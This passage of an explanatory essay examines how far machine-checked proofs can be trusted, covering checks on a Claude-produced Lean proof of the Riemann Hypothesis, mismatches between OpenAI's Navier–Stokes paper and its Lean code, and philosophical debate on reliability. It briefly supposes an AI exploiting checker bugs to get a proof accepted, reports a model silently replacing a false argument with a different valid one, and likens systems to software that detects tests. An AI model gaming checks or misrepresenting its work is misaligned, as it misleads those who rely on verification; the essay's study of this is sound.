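According to Mint, con-leche and con-ron are each accompanied by a formal proof that the checker can't accept an incorrect proof. This is much stronger evidence than a good score on 97 tests, because it covers inputs that nobody thought to test. However, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so a proof that a checker never accepts a false theorem must assume something beyond Lean's usual axioms or cover only part of the language. Such a proof also applies only to the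 program as written, so a fault in the compiler or hardware could still cause a wrong result.

Sutherland then checked which axioms the proof uses and found that its five main theorems, including the Riemann Hypothesis, depend only on the three standard axioms. This rules out the one-line trick of declaring the hypothesis as an axiom, and the less obvious one of burying an unproved assumption somewhere in the 17 million lines.

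### The right theorem

These checks matter only if the final theorem is the Riemann Hypothesis. A valid proof can be about a different version of a famous problem. OpenAI's September 2026 result, for example, was about a forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem.

Lean users had worried about such cases for some time. Rute (2025) proposed in May that Lean should have an official tool for checking exported proofs and listing their axioms. In December Rute complained that there was still no clear notion of correctness for a proof from a crank or an AI system. By November 2026 Lean had an official program for comparing a proof with the statement it is supposed to prove.

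According to Reservoir, a directory of Lean software, an earlier program of this kind called SafeVerify takes two compiled files and checks whether the second implements the theorems in the first. The first file contains only the statements, and a person can write it in a few lines. The second is the submission, which can be any length. The program compares the two automatically, so nobody has to search the submission for a subtly altered definition.

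In this case nobody had to write the statement, because Mathlib already contained one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* as part of a larger project on these functions. The statement is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is ½. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input, so Mathlib's version returns a stand-in value.

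Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. Others had published the statement before he began, so he could not have adjusted it to suit his proof. Loeffler and Stoll had also used their definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem about prime numbers in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. If they had defined the functions badly, that proof would probably have failed.

Head Topics reports that Sutherland also looked at whether the proof could be used to establish other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. This can reduce the need to trust the definition of the zeta function. In 2002, for example, Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the Riemann Hypothesis is true exactly when the following inequality holds for every positive whole number *n*:

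σ(*n*) ≤ *H* + *e*ᴴ ln *H*

Here σ(*n*) is the sum of the numbers that divide *n*, and *H* is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. For *n* = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28. *H* is about 3.103, so the right-hand side is about 28.32, and the inequality holds narrowly. A reader can understand this statement without knowing about complex numbers. If someone used Alpöge's theorem to prove it in Lean, a mistake in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function could no longer change what the final statement means.

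Mathematicians use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for conjectures about several families of functions. Alpöge's theorem covers all Dirichlet L-functions but, as unwire.hk points out, not the broader families, so the general result is narrower than some headlines suggested.

### What readers had to trust

Readers had to trust the checkers and Mathlib's definitions, but they did not have to trust Claude. They could ignore how it found the argument, how often it had been wrong before, and whether Alpöge's summary made sense. Most readers also relied on Sutherland and the Lean community to report the checks honestly, since few people spent a day compiling the files themselves. The Lean FRO has an interest in Lean's success, so it matters that mathematicians elsewhere repeated the checks.

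Suppose a reader gave a claim like Alpöge's one chance in a thousand of being right. By the formula for the value of a check, the reader could become 99% sure of the claim only if the checks' combined false-acceptance rate was about one in 100,000 or less. Nobody has measured Lean's rate that precisely, and 97 test proofs are too few to do so.

The confidence therefore came from an argument about how the checks could fail. A false proof would have had to exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, nanoda and every other checker that accepted it, as well as something in con-leche that con-leche's formal soundness proof did not cover. This is possible, but very hard to believe. Babbage argued in the same way for his engine, which nobody could run in full, whereas thousands of people can inspect and run these checkers.

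Claude could have found such a bug by accident while revising its work until Lean accepted it, since a kernel bug might be easier to find than a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The separately written checkers therefore matter more here than they would for a proof by a careful human author. If Claude used only Lean's official kernel while revising, it could not have adapted the proof to bugs in the others. Alpöge's note does not rule out that Claude used other checkers too, but each additional one would have made it harder to succeed by exploiting bugs.

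### Shortening and explaining the proof

Volunteers soon tried to reduce the 17 million lines to a manageable length. ITHome describes a project called rh-trim, which found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the code. Most of the rest formalized established mathematics that the argument needed and Mathlib lacked. Automatically removing unused code cut the total by only about 8%, and the shortened version never compiled.

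Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic did much better by having Claude rewrite the proof. On 25 November they released a readable version with about 300,000 lines and a compact one with about 76,000, less than half a per cent of the original. Sernau said they had expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplified it, and then repackaged it. This revealed repetition spread across many files. They also replaced some parts with entirely new arguments. An ordinary computer can compile the result in an hour or two.

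Rewriting a proof so drastically would normally be risky because each change could introduce a mistake, but Lean could reject any change that broke the argument, so Claude was free to experiment. Sernau's team checked the result with Lean's kernel, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron, and compared the theorems with the intended statements. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo announced on 26 November that he had finished checking the compact version too. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that none of his software found an error and that Sutherland's checks also went well.

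The shorter proof makes it less likely that the original was accepted only because of a hidden kernel bug. If the original had relied on one, the rewrite would have had to rely on the same bug or a different one, even with more than 99% of the code removed. The two proofs aren't fully independent evidence, though, because Claude worked from the original.

At 76,000 lines, the proof is still too long for most people to read, and Sernau's team said that no mathematician had yet read all of it. Several people are trying to explain it in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein's 265-page draft of 22 November, written with help from Claude and two other AI systems, still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI systems did much of the work on both, and nobody has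 independently reviewed either in full.

These drafts give mathematicians some idea of why the proof works. Root.cz says Rubinstein divides the main argument into 15 steps and finds unexpected links between prime numbers and elliptic curves, a much-studied family of equations. One central idea is to construct objects that are divisible by a very large number but can't be very large. Number theorists have long used simple versions of this idea. For example, a whole number divisible by 1,000 that lies between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero. In Alpöge's proof, the conflict between divisibility and size leads to estimates involving the critical value of ½.

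Lean checks the proof but not the drafts that explain it, and an AI system can misdescribe a step even when the proof is correct. Mathematicians who want to use the method will therefore have to check the drafts against the code.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. No result could have met those conditions within two days, so the listing doesn't show that the institute doubted the proof. The wait gives people time to find faults that the first reviewers missed. A proof that several kernels have accepted needs that time much less than a conventional one does, but mathematicians may use the wait to understand the argument.

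On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the result to a wider family called Dedekind zeta functions, for certain kinds of number system. Someone outside the company checked the Lean code a day later and found that it compiled but relied on three additional axioms, which the company had disclosed. Each axiom is meant to express a published theorem that nobody on the project had proved in Lean. The kernel can confirm that the new result follows from the three axioms, but it can't check whether they match the published theorems. According to Root.cz, mathematicians still had to do that themselves.

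## What a machine-checked proof does not establish

When a proof assistant accepts a proof, the reader learns that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Readers usually also want to know whether that statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem, whether the argument in the accompanying paper is right, and why the theorem is true. A proof can pass every available checker and still leave all three questions unanswered.

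### Proving the wrong statement

A wrong definition can make a theorem trivial to prove. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems. One contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3*x*² + *x* + 5, and wrote that the coefficient of every power of *x* must be odd. But Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power, so in this example the coefficients of *x*³ and all higher powers are 0. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and any theorem about all such polynomials would be trivially true.

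No polynomial met that definition, so anyone could have used it to prove that every polynomial with odd coefficients has exactly 17 roots. A claim about all members of an empty collection is true because no member can contradict it. The repaired definition applies only to coefficients up to the polynomial's highest power.

Contradictory assumptions have the same effect. Suppose a theorem begins "let *n* be a whole number greater than 10 and less than 5". No such number exists, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof that such an *n* makes the Riemann Hypothesis true. The conflict is obvious here, but a research theorem may have many assumptions that depend on definitions in other files. Listing the axioms a proof uses wouldn't reveal the conflict, because Lean doesn't count a theorem's assumptions as axioms.

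Sometimes the original problem is misstated. One problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős is to find whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! is the product of the numbers from 1 to *n*. Both *a* and *b* must also exceed a given fraction of *n*, and *a* + *b* must exceed *n* by a certain margin. Setting *b* = *n* makes both products equal to *a*! × *n*!, and *a* can then be made large enough to meet the other conditions. The source had left out an upper limit on *a* + *b*, without which the problem is easy.

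Contributors have fixed 291 errors of these kinds:

| Kind of error | Example | Number fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading Lean's grammar | A misplaced bracket turned "does this ratio grow without limit?" into "is this ratio infinite?" | 9 |
| Misunderstanding Lean's definitions | The polynomials with odd coefficients | 103 |
| Misstating the problem | Leaving out a condition that the source gives | 140 |
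| Missing an unwritten convention | The source means "for all large enough *n*" but doesn't say so | 23 |
| Repeating an error from the literature | "Equal to" where an earlier paper had "at most" | 15 |
| Following a mathematical mistake in the source | Erdős's missing upper limit | 1 |

Human reviewers check every contribution, but errors still get through. An audit of 100 statements from one release found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. The weaker statements are the most dangerous, because someone could prove one and believe they had proved the intended theorem. The sample is small, but a rate of three in 100 is almost certainly far higher than the kernel's own false-acceptance rate, so if a checked proof of a new theorem is misleading,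 the statement is the first place to look.

The project catches many errors by having AI systems try to prove and disprove its statements. When a system succeeds, people inspect the result and usually find that the statement was wrong. Some errors are harmless. The formal version of another Erdős problem contained an unintended assumption, but the AI system's proof never used it.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its code

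The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it until the breakdown. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. OpenAI published a paper and Lean code, which took another 17 hours to write and check with a different model, GPT-6 Astra.

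The formal statement gave little cause for concern, because OpenAI took it almost unchanged from the *Formal Conjectures* collection rather than writing it to suit the proof. It covers two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem, the two that allow an outside force. The code compiled, and the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the community therefore seems to agree the proof is correct.

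But OpenAI had published two arguments, one in the paper and one in the code. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared parts of the two in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) and found that they differ.

In one test, GPT-6 Astra was given a false proof of a simple theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and says that neither factor is negative. Both claims are wrong. At *x* = 0, the expression equals 1, but the product of the supposed factors is −1. The model was asked to write this argument in Lean, but it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

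An AI system that formalizes a paper's proof usually starts from the written proof, drafts code, and revises it until the proof checker Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. This procedure doesn't test whether the code still follows the paper. If the paper's argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different argument.

Lemma 8.6 in OpenAI's paper takes a smooth function *F* on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined, and finds the function whose rate of change in one fixed direction is *F*. According to the paper, controlling the first *m* derivatives of the answer requires controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*. The code proves a weaker result that requires *m* + 5.

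Both arguments split *F* into waves. Let *K* be one plus the frequency of a wave. Controlling one more derivative of *F* makes the bound on the wave smaller by a factor of *K*, while reversing *N* can make it larger by the same factor. In two dimensions, the waves add up to a finite total only if they shrink faster than *K*⁻².

| | Paper | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Extra derivatives of *F* | 4 | 5 |
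| Bound on each wave before reversing *N* | *K*⁻⁴ | *K*⁻⁵ |
| Bound after reversing *N* | *K*⁻³ | *K*⁻⁴ |
| Finite total? | Yes | Yes |

The paper's version therefore looks right too, but Lean checked only the other version, so a reader has to verify the paper's version by hand. The difference may not matter for the main theorem, because the lemma is about functions with infinitely many derivatives, which always have a fifth derivative.

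The two arguments differ further in a later estimate. One step in proving that two solutions of the paper's fluid problem must be identical is to bound the effect of pressure near the edge of a large ball. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The bound in the code also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and Bastounis and colleagues describe the two bounds as hard to compare. The paper cites a known theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, while the code uses an easier special case, which introduces the steepness term. The AI system may have used the special case because a theorem that a paper can cite from a book must be proved in Lean.

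The code establishes the theorem by proving a statement that existed beforehand, and it doesn't rely on the paper. The paper's argument remains unchecked where it differs from the code. Bastounis and colleagues examined only a few passages closely, so readers can't assume that the rest of the paper matches the code. They don't claim that the paper's argument is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen believes that the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

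OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it supports the criticism. If there are two proofs, Lean has checked one and mathematicians have been trying to read the other. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the flow can break down, but it matters to anyone who wants to reuse the four-derivative version of Lemma 8.6, because the Lean code doesn't prove that version.

### Is faithful translation possible?

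Autoformalisation is the use of an AI system to translate ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. If the aim is only to prove a given theorem, the proof assistant's kernel can check whether the system succeeded. It is harder to check that a translation is faithful, because every definition, lemma and argument has to keep its meaning.

Bastounis and colleagues recount that in the spring of 2026 Meta announced Lean versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, with about 45,000 verified declarations. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, examined a book in which Meta said it had formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find one of those formalisations without a fatal error. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mostly with other AI systems, which may well have misinterpreted the mathematics in the same way as the translating system.

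Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate faithfully in every case, because the task is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every program.

Their proof uses an artificial passage in which an author takes an equation containing a number *n* and several unknowns, and defines *s* as the smallest *n* for which it has no solution in whole numbers. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*s* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The remark is obviously true if *s* exists. But if the equation has a solution for every *n*, then *s* does not exist and the passage has no faithful translation, so the translator has to work out whether *s* exists.

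For any computer program, someone can write an equation of this kind that has a solution for a given *n* exactly when the program stops on input *n*. Whether *s* exists then depends on whether the program runs forever on some input. A machine that could solve the halting problem could test the inputs one by one until it found such an input, but if the program stopped on every input, the search would never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method works for every equation either, and that more elaborate definitions make the task even harder.

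Lean might not reveal the mistake. The equation *x* + *y* = *n* always has the solution *x* = *n*, *y* = 0, so *s* doesn't exist. But Lean's function that finds the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. If a translation uses this function, *s* equals 0 and *r* equals 1, and Lean accepts the remark.

This result rules out a translator that always gives an answer and is never wrong, but it implies much less about ordinary papers. No program can decide the truth of every statement about whole numbers, yet mathematicians and AI systems prove theorems all the time. An author who defines the smallest number of some kind would normally prove that one exists, and a translator can require that proof. The theorem also allows a translator to answer "don't know." Bastounis and colleagues say they will publish designs for translators that give only faithful translations.

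The theorem also does not explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. The four-derivative bound is clear, and nothing in the theorem prevented an AI system from stating it in Lean. A practical remedy would be to state each of the paper's lemmas formally and require a proof of every one, as comparison programs already do for main theorems. This would have exposed the difference between *m* + 4 and *m* + 5. But people would then have to check hundreds of formal statements instead of one, and the audit of *Formal Conjectures* suggests that some would be wrong.

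### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data. More than half of the main results have no Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that the manuscripts without one might contain errors.

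OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

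The 17 changed manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but this isn't an estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have checked the whole collection in a day. Andrew Sutherland, who later kept the public record of checks on the Riemann proof, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some unformalised proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. This would help readers judge the model's reliability, which matters most for results Lean has not checked.

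The share of checked results may also vary by subject. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field. He found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

Even when a manuscript has a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. For a famous problem, other people have often written the formal statement already, but many of the October results answer obscure questions. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had invented some of these questions itself, and Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, nobody outside the company could have written formal statements of those questions in advance.

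### Correct but unexplained

A proof can be correct and match its paper exactly without teaching anyone much. In *Discussion* (Buzzard, Rute and colleagues, 2025), an online exchange among Lean users, the Fields medallist Terence Tao wrote that a machine's proof may pass every test and still "lack the penumbra of additional insight and understanding" that human work produces. He explained that mathematicians looking for a proof try different strategies, compare them with earlier work and learn from failed attempts. Some of what they learn reaches readers through choices such as the order of the argument or a change of notation.

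Emily Riehl, another mathematician in the exchange, added that this background makes human proofs more reliable than their text suggests. Authors can often supply a missing step, and a theorem is often true even when its published proof contains a mistake. She therefore defended holding AI-generated proofs to a stricter standard by requiring formal verification.

The Navier–Stokes paper is an example of the loss that Tao described. Gómez-Serrano told NPR that its 166 pages were "not written for humans" and lacked an explanation of which parts were important and which were routine. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any understanding from the paper. In September, 25 Fields medallists signed a statement arguing that solving problems is mainly a means to conceptual understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could damage mathematics.

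One reply is that a proof can be certified first and explained later. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, later the author of the Riemann proof, worked this way on the related Euler equations. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* reports that they got their result on 15 August 2026 and verified it in Lean a week later. Buckmaster called the AI-generated text "AI slop" and meant to rewrite it. He later told NPR that OpenAI's announcement had forced him to publish before he was happy with the writing, although the introduction contained all the key ideas.

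Tao himself published such an explanation in July 2026. He called it a digestion of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials. Alpöge had found the counterexample with Claude.

AI systems may also leave better records from which to write an explanation than human authors do. Eric Vergo pointed out in the exchange with Tao that an AI system's attempts, failures and changes of strategy are all text that people can store and study, while "chalkboards get erased". Tao partly agreed. When he used the AI system AlphaEvolve, he found the records of its intermediate attempts in some ways more interesting than the final results. Timothy Chow objected that publishing every misstep can make an argument harder to follow, so someone still has to select what matters.

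Gómez-Serrano thinks the Navier–Stokes proof could help the field after serious rewriting. Whoever rewrites it will have to choose between the argument in the paper, which is written in ordinary mathematical language, and the argument in the code, which is the only one Lean has checked. Someone who starts from the paper could spend months clarifying a step that turns out to be wrong, even though the theorem is true.

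## Whether a reliable process is reason enough to believe

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether people may believe a result simply because a machine that is usually right produced it. Reliabilists say yes. Some critics object that scientists also need a person who can answer for the result. Others object that people need independent checks to tell which machines are reliable.

### Is a computer proof an experiment?

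The four-colour proof started the argument. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko claimed in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979) that anyone who accepted the proof had changed their idea of what a proof is. Tymoczko's anthology (1986) reprints his paper next to the one by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis.

Tymoczko thought that mathematicians could survey a traditional proof, meaning read it through and check every step. Nobody has done this for the cases that Appel and Haken's computer worked through. Mathematicians believe that part of the proof because they believe the computer worked correctly, and they base that belief on facts about hardware, programs and test runs. Tymoczko concluded that they know the theorem partly by experiment. He imagined a community on Mars that so admires a mathematician called Simon that it accepts "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He argued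 that appealing to a computer has the same form and differs only in how much evidence there is for trusting the authority.

Paul Teller made the main reply in 1980, arguing that Tymoczko confused what a proof is with how people check it. In Teller's view, a series of steps either proves a theorem or doesn't, whether or not anyone can read them all, and a computer is just a new tool for checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that ordinary mathematics already relied on empirical assumptions. For example, someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper assumes that they made no mistakes and that the figures on the page haven't changed.

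These replies answer Tymoczko's claim about proof better than his claim about belief. Secco and Pereira (2017) trace how the dispute came to involve Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments. A computer run has features of both, because the calculation can have only one correct outcome but the machine may fail to produce it. A reader who has only the output therefore needs evidence about the machine.

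Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that people can know a theorem from a computer's proof without relying on empirical evidence. Someone following a long proof uses memory to keep the earlier steps available, but the reliability of memory is not a premise of the proof. Burge thought that seeing a printed claim similarly gives the reader access to the claim without being evidence for it. He held that people are entitled to accept an intelligible message that presents something as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to, because such messages normally come from a rational source. They can have this entitlement without being able to defend it.

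The exception makes Burge's view hard to apply to language models. A model can write intelligible claims and present them as true whether or not anything supports them. Readers of OpenAI's October manuscripts also had the company's warning that some might contain errors. Even users of a proof checker have reason to doubt it once they hear about kernel bugs, and they need evidence about the machine to resolve that doubt. Tymoczko's point about belief therefore seems right for any machine that people have a specific reason to question.

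### Relying on other people

Scientists also rely on colleagues whose work they cannot check. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a 99-author physics paper on the lifetimes of charm particles. No single author could have done the whole experiment or vouched for all of it. If people know something only when they have the evidence for it themselves, none of the 99 knew the result.

Hardwig preferred to say that people can know things through others. Under his principle of testimony, if A has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to believe a claim, then A has good reasons to believe it too. *Contextual Trust* (2023) mentions a stronger version that replaces "has good reasons to believe" with "knows". Hardwig found this conclusion uncomfortable because A lacks B's evidence, which makes A's trust "blind". He still called the trustworthiness of the members of a research community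 "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge" (quoted in Koskinen 2023, *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*).

Hardwig's principle is about relying on a person who has reasons for a belief. A climate simulation doesn't have reasons in that sense, so extending the principle to machines requires a substitute for reasons. Reliabilists propose the machine's tendency to produce correct results.

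### Belief without inspection

Paul Humphreys, whose work on computer simulations gave epistemic opacity its standard definition, also described essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to a person if human limits prevent that person from ever knowing all of its epistemically relevant elements. A person can study a short program they don't understand, but nobody can follow billions of calculations one by one.

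Crooked Timber (2026) treats this as a practical matter, in which people weigh the benefit of an output against the effort of watching the process that produced it. On this view, opacity isn't unique to AI, since human minds are often opaque to each other too.

Julian Newman argues that opacity comes mostly from bad software engineering, because people can understand and correct a well-organized program part by part. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reply that good engineering often hides details on purpose, so that a programmer can use one part without knowing how another works. They accept that most scientific computing is essentially opaque, but argue that scientists can still have good reason to believe the results.

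Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts Alvin Goldman's general theory of justified belief. Goldman compared a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. One good cup from a bad machine is luck, but one from a good machine makes another good cup likely. Durán and Formanek hold that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence for this:

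| Evidence | What researchers do | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Check that the program solves its equations correctly, and compare its results with measurements | The measurements may not cover the new case |
| Robustness analysis | Build several different models and look for results they share | The models may share data or assumptions |
| Past successes and failures | Use techniques that have worked before | A technique may fail in a new field |
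| Expert knowledge | Judge the assumptions and the plausible range of results | Experts have biases of their own |

Researchers can gather all of this without following the simulation's individual steps. Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation strong evidence and expert knowledge rather weak, but they offer no way to measure the strength of either. They also allow the ranking to change when, for example, climate scientists lack the data to validate a simulation, as they often do, and have to depend more on experts.

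Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness analysis with two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts. The other divided the population into regions linked by travel and assumed that people within each region mix evenly. The simulations agreed closely about when the epidemic would peak, although the share of the population infected was 5 to 10% larger in the regional one. Durán and Formanek take the agreement as good reason to believe the timing. But both simulations started from identical initial conditions, so comparing them could not reveal a mistake in those conditions, just as comparing logarithm tables could not reveal an error the tables shared.

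In a later version of the theory that covers AI systems, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, sort the evidence of reliability differently. They distinguish how well the system performs, how well its design fits the science of the field, and whether institutions monitor it, audit it and let people challenge it. They treat reliability as a matter of degree, and no single indicator establishes it in every setting.

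### Who checked the process?

Goldman's theory doesn't require a believer to know that a process is reliable. A child who learns arithmetic from a good textbook has justified beliefs, even without ever investigating the textbook. The theory may be right about the child, but it doesn't help a scientist choose between two AI systems.

Durán and Formanek therefore also require that researchers who rely on a test of a simulation be able to give reasons for trusting the test. For example, a simulation that should start from random conditions can give misleading results if its random-number generator produces a pattern, so researchers need grounds for trusting the generator too. Durán and Formanek call the result a "retrospective reliability chain" and admit that they cannot say where it ends.

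In practice, the chain usually leads back to something people can check without the process in question. AlphaFold's developers compared its predictions with structures other scientists had determined by experiment. Without such a comparison, a record of success can be worthless. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver who never tests her fuel gauge. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right. After a hundred readings, she has recorded no errors but still has no evidence that the gauge works. An AI company would make the same mistake if it measured a model's accuracy by having the model grade its own answers.

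Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that even if AI systems become more accurate than human researchers, their accuracy may not carry over to subjects where nobody has tested them. Confirming that it does requires a check that doesn't rely entirely on those systems. Readers who trust a process because of its track record are therefore relying on independent verification that somebody did earlier.

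### Whether trust needs a person

Koskinen's objection would apply even to an AI system with an excellent record. She starts from what she calls the necessary trust view, which many philosophers who study scientific communities accept. On this view, scientists have to depend on work they can't check, and this is acceptable because they trust colleagues who can take responsibility for it. Trust in this sense differs from reliance because it can be betrayed, as it is when a colleague invents data. A climber who relies on a rope is disappointed if it breaks, but not betrayed.

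A scientist who doesn't understand an instrument, such as a microscope, can trust the people who designed it, because they understand it and can answer for it. Koskinen argues that nobody can answer for an essentially opaque AI system in this way, since even its developers don't know how it reaches its results. This matters especially when a system's design involves value judgments, such as how to trade missed cases against false alarms.

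Koskinen agrees that computational reliabilism describes well how scientists use AI, but objects that it doesn't mention responsibility. She also considers whether a scientist and an AI system could count as a single agent, with the scientist answering for both. But the scientist would have to notice when the system goes wrong. She gives the example of a printed patch of psychedelic colours that makes image classifiers report a toaster whatever else is in the picture. A scientist would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but might miss a less absurd mistake.

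Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, answers with AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. Scientists may rely on it although nobody understands everything it learned, because researchers have tested how reliable it is in particular contexts. On this account, the people who ran the tests still need to be trustworthy, but they can answer for their measurements without understanding the network.

Ortmann's answer seems right about whether to believe a prediction. A test can show how often a system errs even if nobody knows why. The testers can also report missed cases and false alarms separately, so that others can decide whether the balance between them is acceptable. But the testers can vouch only for the system's performance on the kinds of case they tested, so the coverage of the tests matters a great deal.

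Heidari and Mohseni accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge but deny that it is enough for understanding, which they consider one of the aims of science. When a scientist relies on a human expert, somebody in the community still understands the result, but perhaps nobody does when everyone relies on an opaque system. They don't conclude that people should refuse to use such results. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still use lithium that way. Heidari and Mohseni want such findings to be labelled in the scientific record as verified but not yet understood, and want scientists to give priority to explaining them.

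*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) presents the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge; predictions alone aren't scientific knowledge unless they can be derived from established principles; and scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque. The paper keeps the first two and rejects the third, drawing on Alexander Bird's view that a scientific community can know things that no individual member knows.

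Some of the disagreement disappears when an AI system only suggests ideas. Koskinen agrees with Eamon Duede that opacity does no harm if scientists use an AI system to find a hypothesis and then justify it without the system. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that relying on deep learning for answers requires new kinds of principles. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose trusting AI agents only if they are demonstrably competent, expose their claims to refutation and behave with intellectual virtues such as honesty.

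### The engine that changes its rule

In his *Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (1837), Babbage gave an example of how a long record can mislead. He asked readers to imagine watching a calculating engine that displays 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to 100,000,001. Anyone watching would expect 100,000,002 next, but the engine shows 100,010,002.

| Number the observer expects | Number the engine shows | Difference |
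|---|---|---|
| 100,000,001 | 100,000,001 | 0 |
| 100,000,002 | 100,010,002 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,003 | 100,030,003 | 30,000 |
| 100,000,004 | 100,060,004 | 60,000 |
| 100,000,005 | 100,100,005 | 100,000 |

The differences are 10,000 times 1, 3, 6 and 10, the triangular numbers, which come from adding 1, then 2, then 3, then 4. The engine follows this new rule for 2,761 terms before changing again. Its maker set it up from the start to change rules, so the change isn't a malfunction. Babbage used the example to argue that miracles need not violate the laws of nature. They could be rare results of a more general law that God had fixed in advance.

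His theological conclusion is doubtful, but the example shows that any number of rules can fit the same record of outputs and still differ on later ones. Only someone who knew how the engine was set could have predicted the change, as with the table of squares that Lardner described.

Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, passed official laboratory emissions tests for years. When researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust on the road, one car emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's software could recognise a laboratory test and reduce emissions while it ran. More tests of the same type would only have added to the misleading record. A different kind of test exposed the problem, and inspecting the software would have exposed it too.

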